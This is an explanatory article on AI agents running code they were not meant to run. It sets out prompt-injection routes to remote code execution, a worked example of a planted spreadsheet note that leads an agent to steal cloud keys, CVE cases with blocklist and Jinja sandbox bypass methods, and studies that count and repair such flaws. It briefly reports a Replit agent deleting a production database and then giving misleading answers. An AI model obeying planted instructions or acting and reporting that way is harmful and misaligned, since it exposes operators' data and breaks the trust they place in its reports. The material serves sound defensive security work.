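# Unexpected code execution by AI agents that generate and run code

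## What is unexpected code execution by an AI agent?

Unexpected code execution is a security failure in which an AI agent causes a computer to run code that the agent's operator never meant it to run. Usually an outsider causes this by influencing something the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks, lists the problem as threat T11 in its guide to agentic threats and as ASI05 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Researchers also use an older name, code injection. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term to mean that an agent generates and runs code derived from untrusted input.

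### Agents, tools and shells

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send a message on its own. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model receives the results and continues choosing actions until the task is complete.

Most agents act through tool calls. The developer gives the model a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool's name and arguments, typically in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values. A weather tool, for example, might accept a city and a date. The surrounding program runs the tool with those arguments and returns the forecast to the model as text. As long as the tool never treats the arguments as code, a misled model can do no worse with it than request the wrong forecast.

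Other tools let an agent do far more. A code interpreter runs whatever code the model gives it, usually Python. A shell is the program behind a computer's command line, and an agent with a shell tool can do nearly anything a person could do there, such as install software, delete folders or copy files to another machine. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the guide that contains T11, lists generating and running code among an agent's built-in tools, alongside web browsing and mathematics.

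Remote code execution (RCE) is the ability of an outsider to run code of their choosing on someone else's machine. It is among the worst outcomes in security because the code inherits the permissions of the program that runs it, including access to its files, passwords and network connections. In conventional software, an attacker normally needs a bug to gain this ability. An agent with a code interpreter runs arbitrary code by design, and this feature becomes a vulnerability once someone other than the user can influence what the code does.

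### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Database programmers faced a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written site includes them in its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the command with a placeholder, and the site sends the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine cannot interpret that text as an instruction.

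Language models have no built-in separation between commands and other text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts the two attacks on this point. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a document as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts what should follow.

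Prompt injection exploits this. It is any text that a model treats as instructions against the wishes of its user or operator, and it is indirect when the text arrives in material the agent reads. In its report on the NCSC's post, the news outlet The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV asking the system to approve them for interview.

Developers can train models to discount instructions found in documents and run detectors over incoming text. The NCSC argues that both methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. A well-trained model may ignore nearly every planted instruction, but an attacker who can try many times needs only one to work. The NCSC prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone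 with less authority tricks into acting for them, though it adds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not carry over to language models.

### The chain from input to execution

In an attack of this kind, untrusted input reaches the model and shapes its output. That output then reaches a sink, a point in the program where data is executed, such as Python's `eval` function (which runs a string of text as code) or a call to the shell. The privileges of the process containing the sink determine how much harm the code can do.

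Microsoft (2026) documented a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, that let a single prompt start the Windows calculator on the machine running the agent. Security researchers use the calculator in demonstrations because it is harmless and because a flaw that can start it can generally start something worse. The model interpreted the prompt, chose a tool and filled in its parameters, and the framework passed those parameters into code. The attack needed no malicious attachment or memory-corruption bug. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-26030 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

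Breaking any one link stops or limits the attack. The hardest link to break is the first, keeping hostile text away from the model, because an agent that handles email or browses the web has to read what strangers write. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) reports trials of several content filters but excludes the whole category from its set of defences for coding agents as too immature.

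A model's output is easier to constrain when the agent's task is narrow. In *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*, Velida describes a chatbot for personal health data with twelve read-only tools. A tool that expects a date passes the model's argument through a date parser, which rejects anything else. Even if an injected instruction takes over the model completely, the most it can obtain from that tool is the record for the wrong day. The chatbot also has no `eval`, shell or code interpreter, the obvious places where model output could run as code. Velida still warns against complacency, because the model supplies the tools' parameters and the agent runs inside a container that an attacker might compromise.

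Privileges are the last link. If they are reduced, the code still runs but can reach less. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* assigns only one control to ASI05, a sandbox enforced by the operating system, assuming that malicious content has already reached the model.

### A worked example: the sales spreadsheet

Suppose a sales manager uploads a spreadsheet of orders to an agent and asks for revenue by region. One column contains delivery notes that customers typed on the company's website. One customer has addressed a note to any AI system that reads the file. The customer claims that the figures will be wrong unless the analysis first loads a certain settings file, which holds the keys to the company's cloud account, and sends its contents to a web address for "validation".

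1. The manager uploads the spreadsheet. The trust decision here is to treat the file as the company's own, although strangers wrote part of it.
2. The agent's program copies the rows into the model's context, the text from which the model works. The developer has trusted the model to keep the manager's request and a customer's note apart.
3. The model writes a Python script. Most of it adds up revenue, and a few lines open the settings file and send its contents away. The program now accepts the whole script as an expression of what the manager wants.
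4. The interpreter runs the script. Somebody decided, when building the agent, that generated code needs no check before it runs.
5. The script opens the settings file. This succeeds because the operator runs the interpreter under an account that can read the cloud keys, trusting every script with them in order to analyse a spreadsheet.
6. The script connects to the customer's address. The network rules trust running code to contact any destination.

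The manager receives a correct table of revenue by region and has no reason to suspect anything. But the customer decided part of what Python ran on the company's machine, which is in practice remote code execution, even though the customer never connected to that machine or found a bug in Python.

A different decision at any of these points could have blocked part of the attack. If the program had dropped the notes column, which the task did not need, the instruction would never have reached the model. An agent whose only tool sums one column by another could not have carried out the theft. If the interpreter had run in a sandbox without the settings file, step 5 would have failed with an error. Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped step 6, but the script could still have printed the keys in its results, and an agent that can also send email might then have emailed them out.

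### How OWASP words the threat

T11 is titled "Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks". In OWASP's summary, attackers "exploit AI-generated execution environments to inject malicious code, trigger unintended system behaviors", or run unauthorised scripts. This wording is a little awkward, since people normally build the environment and the model generates the code. A longer description in the same guide is clearer: attackers exploit the running of AI-generated code, leading to unsafe code, privilege escalation (gaining rights the attacker did not have) or direct compromise of the system.

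In one scenario, an attacker manipulates an agent that manages a company's servers into generating scripts for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. Hidden commands in the scripts extract secrets and switch off logging. The damage could be large because a program that sets up servers needs extensive rights over them. In another scenario, a workflow automation system runs AI-generated scripts containing backdoors that no security check caught.

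In the third scenario, an attacker uses ambiguous language to get an email agent to leak sensitive messages through POP3, a protocol for downloading mail. This scenario hardly involves code, since it includes no script or interpreter and the agent seems only to use the mail access it already has. Treating it as typical would make T11 seem much broader than its title suggests.

The later entry, ASI05, is more specific. It is part of the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published on 9 December 2025 after work with more than 100 experts. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, summarises ASI05 as unsafe code generation, deserialization or shell execution triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs. Deserialization means rebuilding program objects from saved text or bytes, which can run code if the data determines the object type. Including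 it extends the entry to attacks in which the model never writes a program.

According to Velida, the ASI05 entry focuses on code execution that leads to compromise of the host or container, persistence, or sandbox escape. The host is the machine or account outside the sandbox, while a container is a common kind of isolated environment for running software. Persistence means the attacker keeps access after the original task has ended. A sandbox escape is an effect outside the sandbox that its rules were meant to prevent. These outcomes have their own entry because they require defences in the host and the runtime, beyond ordinary controls on tool use.

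Sotiropoulos illustrates the entry with an attack credited to the firm Positive Security. The target was Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent. A routine task led the agent to an attacker-controlled web page, where text prompted it to download and run a script. The agent did so inside a Docker container. The attacker's commands then exploited misconfigurations to escape the container and run code on the host.

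### Where the category ends

The threat most similar to unexpected code execution is tool misuse, which OWASP lists as T2 and ASI02. OWASP describes it as an attacker manipulating an agent into abusing its tools while "operating within authorized permissions". In one of the guide's examples, an attacker tricks a booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one. The reservation function runs as its developer wrote it, but with the wrong number of seats as input.

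We can distinguish tool misuse from code execution by what the attacker influenced. A case is tool misuse if the developer fixed the operation and the attacker changed only its arguments. It is code execution if the attacker influenced the operation itself, by getting new program text or a new command to run. A limit on seats per booking can prevent misuse of a booking tool, but no comparable limit exists for a tool that accepts any program.

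Tool misuse and unexpected code execution overlap when an agent has a shell tool. OWASP's scenarios for tool misuse include a prompt injection that leads an agent to run a malicious command in its shell, which most engineers would call code execution. Both labels fit because the condition that tool misuse stays "within authorized permissions" rules out almost nothing when permission to use a shell is permission to run any command.

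*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, turns the definitions into rules for classifying incidents. An incident counts as ASI05 if code or command execution, unsafe deserialization or a sandbox escape reached "a path that should not have been executable". The shell case is still arguable under this test, because the tool was supposed to run commands but a stranger's text was not supposed to reach it. The registry avoids this difficulty by allowing several category codes for each of the 451 records within OWASP's scope, with one marked as dominant.

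### Attacks and accidents

An agent can also run destructive code without an attacker's involvement. According to Sotiropoulos, a coding agent from the company Replit invented a maintenance task, ran a command that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. OWASP's publications classify this incident differently. Its threat guide lists the deletion under supply chain attacks, whereas *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses it as the example of a rogue agent, ASI10. In another incident, an attacker slipped a destructive prompt into the source repository of Amazon's Q coding assistant. The guide lists that one under supply chain, and the launch post lists it under tool misuse. Incident counts by category will therefore depend on who classified the incidents.

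Definitions disagree about whether an attacker is necessary. T11's definition begins with attackers. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* paraphrases ASI05 as agents generating or executing unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review, which would cover a mistake with no attacker involved. Velida's definition covers "unexpected or adversarial" execution and extends to developers who ship a model's code without fully reading it, where the model may have introduced an exploitable flaw unprompted.

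Distinguishing accidents from attacks is still useful because an accident involves no planted text for a filter to catch. Even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection could delete the wrong database. Restricting privileges helps in both cases. The Replit agent could not have destroyed production data if its credentials had not given it access to that data. An accident may wipe a disk, but it is unlikely to send cloud keys to a particular stranger's server. An attacker can aim for that result and, after a failure, try again with different wording.

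## How do applications end up running text that a model wrote?

Applications usually run text that a model wrote because a developer designed them to. Passing a model's output to a function such as `eval` is a quick way to build a calculator, a chart or a search filter. Most of the flaws below began as features like these. Vendors have patched most of them, some more than once.

### Functions that run text

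In Python, the language of nearly all these cases, the two main functions for running text as code are `eval` and `exec`. `eval` takes a single expression and returns its value, so `eval("3 * 7")` gives 21. `exec` runs a whole program, with imports, loops and function definitions. The difference matters less for security than it might seem, because even a single expression can call a function that deletes files or starts another program.

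Data-analysis libraries also have functions that can run text as code. pandas, the usual Python library for working with tables, has an `eval` function for formulas over columns. Langroid, a framework for building agents, passed this function a formula that the model had filled in. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker who could steer the model could have used this flaw, CVE-2025-46725, to run commands on the host.

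A developer can also create a sink by inserting the model's text into a shell command. Many tools are thin wrappers around a command-line program, including many that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface in which a server program offers each tool. For example, an MCP server that converts documents might receive a filename from the model, paste it into a command and pass the whole string to the shell. The shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of the next, and several other characters have similar effects, so a "filename" containing one of them can carry a second command. The tool call is still valid, because the schema requires only that the filename be text.

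The remedy is to start the conversion program directly and pass the filename as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets the filename. In Python, this means passing a list to the `subprocess` functions without setting `shell=True`. But many programs treat an argument that begins with a dash as an option, and some options write files or launch other programs, so the server should also check that the value looks like a filename.

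### Sums that ran as Python

LangChain is a popular open-source framework for building applications on language models. One of its early components, LLMMathChain, answered maths questions by having the model translate them into Python and running the result. A user could instead ask for code that did something other than maths. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) records that prompt injection could run arbitrary code through `exec` in every LangChain version up to 0.0.131.

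The fix replaced `exec` with numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. Replacing a general programming language with a small one is the right kind of repair, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023), an attacker could still run arbitrary code in LangChain 0.0.245 through numexpr's `evaluate` function. LangChain patched this in version 0.0.308. A developer who adopts a "safe" evaluator is exposed to whatever it does internally with the text, which the library's name doesn't reliably indicate.

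PALChain applied the same idea to word problems. It is named after program-aided language models, a technique in which the model writes a short program and Python computes the answer. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) rates the flaw in PALChain 9.8 out of 10 for severity and lists LangChain versions before 0.0.236 as affected. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the attack with a "maths question" that told the model to load Python's operating-system module and list the files in a folder. The model wrote the two lines of code needed to do this, and the server ran them.

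LangChain responded by checking the generated code for dangerous operations before running it, and by moving PALChain from the main package to a separate one for experimental features. The check needed several more fixes, for reasons that apply well beyond LangChain.

### Charts that ran as Python

Vanna is a Python library that turns questions in plain English into database queries. Researchers at JFrog expected to find an SQL injection in it, but found a more serious flaw in its charting feature. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) explains that Vanna asked the model to write charting code for each result and ran that code with `exec`. Charting was on by default, so any application that let outsiders submit questions to Vanna's `ask` function was exposed. JFrog's finding is numbered CVE-2024-5565. Tong Liu, a security researcher, found the same flaw independently, and it received a second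 number, CVE-2024-5826.

Vanna calls the model twice, so an instruction has to get through the first call to reach the charting step. The first call turns the user's question into SQL, and the database rejects anything that isn't valid SQL. JFrog's researchers first told the model to ignore its instructions and laugh, which ended in a syntax error. But a valid query can consist of only quoted text, so they asked for such a query with their instruction inside the quotation marks. The database accepted it, and Vanna copied the query into its second prompt, which is used to generate charting code. The model then followed the instruction and placed the researchers' code at the top of the chart program. Validating the first output as SQL did not make it safe to use in another prompt.

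Vanna's maintainer responded with a hardening guide for users, so each application developer has to know that a charting option can run arbitrary Python and decide whether to switch it off. Switching it off removes this particular route to code execution. Developers who want charts could have the model choose a chart type and two columns, and draw the chart with fixed code.

### Arguments that ran as Python

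In LangChain and Vanna, the model writes a program. Two documented flaws also let the model's arguments to typed tool calls run as code, which such calls should prevent.

One example is CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in Semantic Kernel that let a prompt start the Windows calculator. Microsoft demonstrated it with an agent that finds hotels. The model's only job was to call a search function with a city. Semantic Kernel's in-memory store then built a filter for its records by pasting the city between two quotation marks in a line of Python, which it ran with `eval`. As in SQL injection, a city name that contained a quotation mark ended the quoted text early, and Python treated the rest of the name as code. The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent's search tool used this store with its default settings.

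The other flaw was in vLLM, a program that runs language models on a server and answers requests from applications. Qwen3-Coder, a model for programming, writes its tool calls as tagged text, and a parser in vLLM converts each value into a Python number, list or other type. Miggo, a security company, traced the code and found that the parser fell back on `eval` when a value was not of a standard type and could not be decoded as JSON. `eval` turns the text `[1, 2]` into a list, but it also runs any other Python expression it receives. Python has a narrower function, `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts plain values such as numbers, strings and lists and rejects function calls.

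The flaw took effect only if the operator had turned on tool calling and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the parameter's type was undefined or unrecognised, according to OSV (2026), a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, the flaw was introduced with the parser in July 2025 and affected versions from 0.10.0 until 0.10.1.1, which fixed it on 20 August. GitHub lists the same flaw as GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw.

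That advisory, which CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025) reproduces, describes the attacker as any authenticated user who can get the model to pass code as an argument. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw "important" rather than critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials. That reasoning is sound for direct attacks on the server, but it is weaker for a company whose staff run web-browsing agents on a shared vLLM server, because an attacker could put the text on a web page and an employee's agent would supply the login.

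The parser ran the value on the model server while it was still assembling the tool call, before the agent's own program had received anything to inspect. The common defence of having the agent check tool calls and refuse unsafe ones therefore could not have prevented the damage.

### Why blocking dangerous names keeps failing

When developers discover that model output reaches `eval`, they often first try to fix it with a blocklist, a list of forbidden names. PALChain parsed the generated program into a syntax tree, an outline of the code's structure, and searched the tree for forbidden code. With its restrictions switched on, it rejected every import statement and every call to `system`, `exec`, `execfile` or `eval`.

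Unit 42 bypassed it with `__import__`, a built-in Python function that loads a module, as an import statement does. But it appears in a syntax tree as an ordinary function call, and its name was not among the four. Once the researchers had loaded a module for starting other programs, they could run shell commands. NVD's *CVE-2023-44467 Detail* describes this as a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-36258.

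LangChain lengthened the list. In February 2024, GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) described a bypass of that fix through attributes the list had missed. Every value in Python links to its type, and each type links to the more general types above it, which can list the types derived from them. Code can follow these links from something as harmless as an empty list to a class that loads modules, and so regain what the checker was meant to forbid. Safety, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, reports another incomplete fix, CVE-2024-38459.

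LangChain has in effect stopped presenting PALChain's check as a security boundary. The published source code now blocks six function names and nine attributes, but LangChain warns in the documentation that these guardrails "will not deter sophisticated attackers" and do not replace a sandbox. The class will not start until the developer sets an option called `allow_dangerous_code`.

Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated the problem and built stricter protections. Their validator accepted only a lambda, a one-line function, and checked it against a list of dangerous names. The application then ran the lambda with Python's built-in functions removed. Microsoft's researchers bypassed all three measures with a valid lambda that followed the links between types. Several of the names it used were not on the list, and it did not use the removed functions.

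A blocklist matches particular ways of writing code, but the developer wants to forbid an effect, and Python has a great many ways to write code with the same effect. Every library loaded into the process can add more.

The fix in Semantic Kernel 1.39.4 relies mainly on an allowlist. It permits only certain kinds of syntax, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values, and only calls to approved functions. The only bare name a filter may use is the lambda's own parameter. A blocklist of attributes remains as an extra layer. An allowlist is practical here because a search filter needs little of Python. It is harder to apply one to PALChain, whose purpose is to run programs.

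An even simpler fix for the hotel search would be to compare each record's city with the supplied value in ordinary code, instead of building a line of Python to run.

### Flaws that bypass the model

Software for building agents can also contain code execution flaws that involve no prompt injection. Langflow, an open-source tool for assembling agent workflows on a visual canvas, lets users write custom components in Python. Its server could check whether submitted code was valid, but the check ran parts of that code. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could send it a program without logging in or involving a model. Langflow fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in version 1.3.0, and in May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

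The official records for the model-mediated flaws report no attacks. GCVE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) includes CISA's assessment of the Vanna flaw, which lists a proof of concept but no attacks and classes the flaw as not automatable. CISA made that assessment on the day the record appeared, so it does not cover later events. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26030* lists the Semantic Kernel flaw as not exploited and exploitation as unlikely, despite a severity score of 9.9. One plausible reason for the difference from Langflow is that attacks through a model take more effort. An attacker can scan the internet for Langflow servers and send each one the same request, whereas an attack through a model has to fit the application's prompts and may fail on any given attempt. Defenders may also miss more of the attacks through a model, because the malicious request looks like a question.

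While developing AutoGen Studio, an interface for building agents, Microsoft (2026) found and fixed a flaw that let a web page reach a privileged control service on the machine running the agent. Accepting only local connections does not protect such a service from outsiders if the agent browses the web, because the agent opens their pages on the same machine. The affected part never appeared in a release on the Python Package Index, from which most users would install the program. Fixing such a flaw requires ordinary access control, in which the service authenticates and authorises whatever connects to it. Training the model to resist injection would not substitute for that.

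### How common these flaws are

Tong Liu and colleagues made the first large attempt to count code execution flaws in software built on language models. Their tool, LLMSmith, uses static analysis, which examines source code without running it. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports that, in an early version of the work, the researchers found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of which allowed remote code execution. It also reports that they then tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, 16 to remote code execution and one to SQL injection. The frameworks have changed a great deal since, so this one-in-three rate may no longer hold.

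Static analysis can show that the code contains a path to a sink, but not whether a model will ever send anything harmful along it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group, addressed this in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* with AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that runs agents on many varied prompts and checks for failures. It is "directed" because it steers the prompts towards chosen sinks, and "greybox" because it uses partial feedback from inside the program. It looks for taint-style vulnerabilities, in which untrusted data reaches a sink. The work has led to 23 CVE numbers.

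TaintP2X traces possible paths through code from model output to sinks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report such paths across 75 open-source repositories. Developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five.

The most recent tool, AgentLens, combines the two approaches. It maps an agent's components, known weaknesses and built-in defences, derives possible attack paths from the map, and then tries each path in a realistic multi-turn conversation. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it on five popular programming agents. It produced about 70 paths and triggered a vulnerability in 44 cases, though these include unauthorised file access and network requests as well as code execution. On Langflow it found 11 vulnerabilities, while AgentFuzz found three and Agent Audit, a static tool, found none. The comparison covers only one application and comes from AgentLens's developers, but it suggests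 that the earlier counts were too low.

None of these projects set out to separate flaws that need a model from those that merely occur in AI software. Ma and colleagues did so with a dataset called LiLCVE. They started from 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software, and collected 2,888 vulnerability records. Five researchers reviewed the records and reconstructed how an attack would proceed. They kept 116 and divided them into two classes:

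- 41 are "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities, where the attack depends on something the model does, such as writing code, choosing a tool or producing output that other software then parses.
- 75 are "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerabilities, which sit in systems built around language models but need no action by the model. One example is a flaw that runs code when a program loads a malicious model file.

In the first class, 20 of the 41 cases involve generated code or expressions that reach a sink such as `eval`. Seven involve generated database queries, seven involve tool actions, and seven involve the display or parsing of model output. Slightly over half of the 41 have a "critical" rating, a larger share than in the other class. The paper gives this gap as both 15.5 and 28.8 percentage points, so its direction is more reliable than its size. Ma and colleagues also cite an earlier collection of 1,229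 vulnerabilities in which a model was a necessary step in only 11, so an organisation that counts every flaw in its AI software will mostly count conventional ones.

### How well models repair them

Ma and colleagues also used LiLCVE to test whether AI can fix the flaws in the benchmark, combining five repair systems with four models. A patch succeeded only if it blocked the original attack and its variants, the software still built, and normal features kept working. The tests replayed predetermined malicious outputs, so they measured whether the code was repaired, not whether a model could resist injection.

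On average, the systems fixed 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for the ecosystem flaws. The gap varied widely. OpenHands, a programming agent, fixed 60.0% of the ecosystem flaws and 41.5% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws when running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 56.0% and 53.7% on GPT-5.2-Codex. None of the four models is among the strongest now available, so the results are better evidence of which flaws are hard to fix than of what AI can currently repair.

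OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 15 of the 20 flaws involving generated code, but only two of the seven involving queries and two of the seven involving tool actions. Ma and colleagues suggest that flaws in generated code were easier to repair because a call to `exec` or `eval` marks the place that needs fixing, whereas a safe limit on queries or tool use depends on what the application legitimately does.

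One failed repair repeated PALChain's mistake in SQL. LlamaIndex, another framework for building on language models, ran model-written SQL in the database SQLite. An attacker could use SQLite's command for attaching a second database to create files on the machine (CVE-2024-12911). The repair agent's patch searched each query for forbidden keywords, so it also blocked harmless queries containing a name like "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authorizer, which lets an application permit or deny each action a query would perform. Their patch denies attachment and still allows ordinary reads, whatever words the query contains.

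## How can templates, saved objects and displayed output run code?

Filling in a template, reloading a saved object and showing a model's reply on a web page all pass text to software that may execute it. A developer who searches a program for `eval` and shell calls will find many of the flaws described so far but will miss these operations, which look like ordinary data handling.

### Templates are small programs

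A template is text with gaps for a program to fill, such as an email that begins "Dear" followed by a customer's name. AI applications often use templates to assemble prompts. Jinja2, a popular template engine for Python, marks each gap with double braces. Between the braces it accepts any expression in its own small language, and it computes the result. This example shows why it matters how a stranger's text gets into a template:

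```python
from jinja2 import Environment
env = Environment()
note = "{{ 6 * 7 }}"     # a stranger typed this

env.from_string("Note: {{ text }}").render(text=note)
# result: Note: {{ 6 * 7 }}

env.from_string("Note: " + note).render()
# result: Note: 42
```

In the first call, the developer wrote the whole template and supplied the stranger's text as a value, which Jinja copies into the result without evaluating. In the second call, the developer joined the text to the template before Jinja compiled it, so Jinja treated the stranger's braces as part of the program. Security researchers call this server-side template injection.

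Multiplication is harmless, but Jinja expressions can also read an object's attributes and call its methods. A template can start from an empty string and follow the same links between types that bypassed PALChain's blocklist. Those links lead to classes with methods written in Python, and every Python function keeps a reference to the global names of the module that defined it. If that module imported Python's operating-system module, the template can use it to start programs.

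A model can supply the template text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe a case from the AgentFuzz research in which an application passed a model's reply straight to `from_string`. The attacker asked the model to repeat template syntax from the prompt in its reply, and rendering that reply ran an operating-system command.

### A template inside a model file

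Chat models take conversations in a particular layout, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. A chat template is a Jinja template that produces this layout, and publishers often store the template in the model file. llama-cpp-python, a library for running models on one's own computer, compiled the stored template with an ordinary Jinja environment. OSV's *llama-cpp-python vulnerable to Remote Code Execution by Server-Side Template Injection* (2024) rates the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

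The person who reported the flaw demonstrated it by overwriting the template in a small Qwen chat model with a hex editor, a program for changing a file's individual bytes. Loading the altered file compiled the new template. The first chat message then rendered the template, which ran a command on the machine.

The library used the stored template only if the developer had not chosen a chat format and the library did not recognise the template as standard. The second condition gave no protection, because an attacker's template would not match a standard one. The library also rendered the template before the model received the message, so neither safety training nor a check on the model's output could have stopped the attack. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw.

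### What a sandboxed template can still do

Haystack, a framework from deepset, builds applications as pipelines of components. deepset's *Haystack 2.3.1* lists six components that rendered templates insecurely. Four of them build prompts, one reshapes data and one decides which component runs next. The flaw, CVE-2024-41950, exposed applications that let users create and run their own pipelines. OSV's *Insecure Jinja2 templates rendered in Haystack Components can lead to RCE* suggests letting users choose only from preselected templates as a workaround. GitLab's *CVE-2024-41950* (2024) dates the disclosure to 31 July 2024.

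According to Miggo, the fix replaced Jinja's ordinary environment with its sandboxed one. The sandboxed environment is a set of checks inside the same Python process, so it does not limit file or network access as an operating-system sandbox does. Jinja's *Sandbox* explains that the environment blocks access to internal attributes by default, including any whose names begin with an underscore. This closes the usual route from a string to the operating-system module, which passes through attributes with such names.

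A sandboxed template can still call ordinary methods on the objects it receives. If an application passes in a customer record that has a `delete` method, the template can delete the customer unless the developer has marked that method as unsafe. Jinja's documentation therefore advises developers to pass only the data a template needs. It also warns that a short template can produce enough output to use up a machine's memory, and that the sandbox does not check JavaScript in the text the template produces.

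Researchers have also escaped from the sandbox. Python strings have a `format` method, whose small template language can read attributes. The sandbox intercepts calls to this method, but NVD's *CVE-2025-27516 Detail* describes how a Jinja filter called `attr` could fetch the original method and avoid the check. An attacker who controlled the template could then run any Python code. Jinja fixed this in version 3.1.6. Version 3.1.5, from December 2024, had already blocked another indirect way to reach the same method, according to release notes reproduced by Linux From Scratch, a guide to building a Linux system by hand.

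Haystack's sandbox also interfered with legitimate work. Two components could no longer return some kinds of object, so deepset's *Haystack 2.5.0* added an `unsafe` option, off by default, that restores the old behaviour. A later release added a better solution for the component that routes data, a setting that treats the route's output as a variable name and passes the value along without rendering a template.

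### Templates that leak without running code

A similar flaw in LangChain's prompt templates, disclosed on 20 November 2025 (GitLab, *CVE-2025-65106*, 2025), had a less severe direct effect. The affected templates could read attributes and look up dictionary items, but they could not call methods. An attacker could therefore extract data from the application but had no direct way to start a program.

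The clearest case involved LangChain's f-string format, which uses single braces and Python's built-in string formatter. LangChain used the formatter to extract variable names from a template but didn't check that they were simple names. For a field such as `{user.name}`, Python returns the whole expression `user.name`, and LangChain accepted it. If the application passed chat message objects to the template, an attacker could follow a message's internal attributes to the process's environment variables, where developers often keep API keys. OSV's *LangChain Vulnerable to Template Injection via Attribute Access in Prompt Templates* (2026) warns that worse attacks might be possible, depending on the objects the application passes in.

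Versions 0.3.80 and 1.0.7 accept only plain variable names in these fields. LangChain also blocked all attribute access in Jinja2 templates, then reversed this in version 1.1.3 because it broke existing templates. The developers now say Jinja2 templates should come only from trusted sources.

The fix for f-strings missed two cases. In April 2026, OSV's *LangChain has incomplete f-string validation in prompt templates* (2026) reported that the template classes for dictionaries and images did not apply the new check. The check also did not catch expressions nested inside a format specifier, the part of a field that sets details such as the number of decimal places. Versions 0.3.84 and 1.2.28 fix both problems. Applications were not affected if the developer wrote the template and users supplied only values.

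### Saved objects that choose their own class

Programs save objects such as chat histories and trained models to reload later. Reloading them is called deserialization, and its danger depends on how much the format lets the saved data control what the program does.

Python's pickle format is an extreme case. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, and these instructions can call almost any function Python can import, with arguments from the file. The loader carries out the instructions as it reads them, so a malicious file can run its code before the program has an object to inspect.

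A plain JSON parser creates only dictionaries, lists, text, numbers, true or false values and nulls, and JSON has no way to express a function call. The program can then check the result against a schema, which might require `quantity` to be a whole number between 1 and 10 and reject unexpected fields. The developer's code then creates an `Order` object from the checked values. An attacker could still set the quantity to 10, but could not make the program create an object of a different class.

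Many model files have had this problem. Ma and colleagues cite CVE-2024-11394, a flaw in the widely used language model library Hugging Face Transformers that let a crafted model file run code when loaded.

### How LangChain mistook a reply for a saved object

LangChain saves its objects as JSON, but its loader adds a feature that plain JSON lacks. A dictionary with the key `lc` represents a saved LangChain object, and the loader rebuilds the object that the dictionary describes. An ordinary dictionary might happen to contain the same key, so the saving functions, `dumps` and `dumpd`, needed to escape it. They did not. GCVE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2025-68664, which an attacker could exploit as follows:

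1. The attacker plants text that leads the model to produce a dictionary containing the `lc` key. The dictionary ends up in a field such as `additional_kwargs` or `response_metadata`, where LangChain keeps extra details about a reply.
2. The application saves the reply. The developer may not realise this is happening, because an older version of LangChain's event streaming and its message history class both save and reload data internally.
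3. `dumps` writes the dictionary unchanged, so it looks the same as an object that LangChain saved on purpose.
4. `load` finds the marker and follows the description. If the dictionary describes a secret, the loader inserts the value of the environment variable it names. If it describes an object, the loader creates that object with the attacker's arguments.

The loader already refused classes from outside LangChain's own packages, but some of the classes it allowed open files or make network connections when a program creates objects from them. The security company Cyata, whose researcher Yarden Porat discovered the flaw, says that creating LangChain objects may lead to arbitrary code execution under certain conditions. Security Affairs' *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure* identifies Jinja2 templates as a possible route. The attacker's saved object would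 contain a template, and rendering that template would run the attacker's code.

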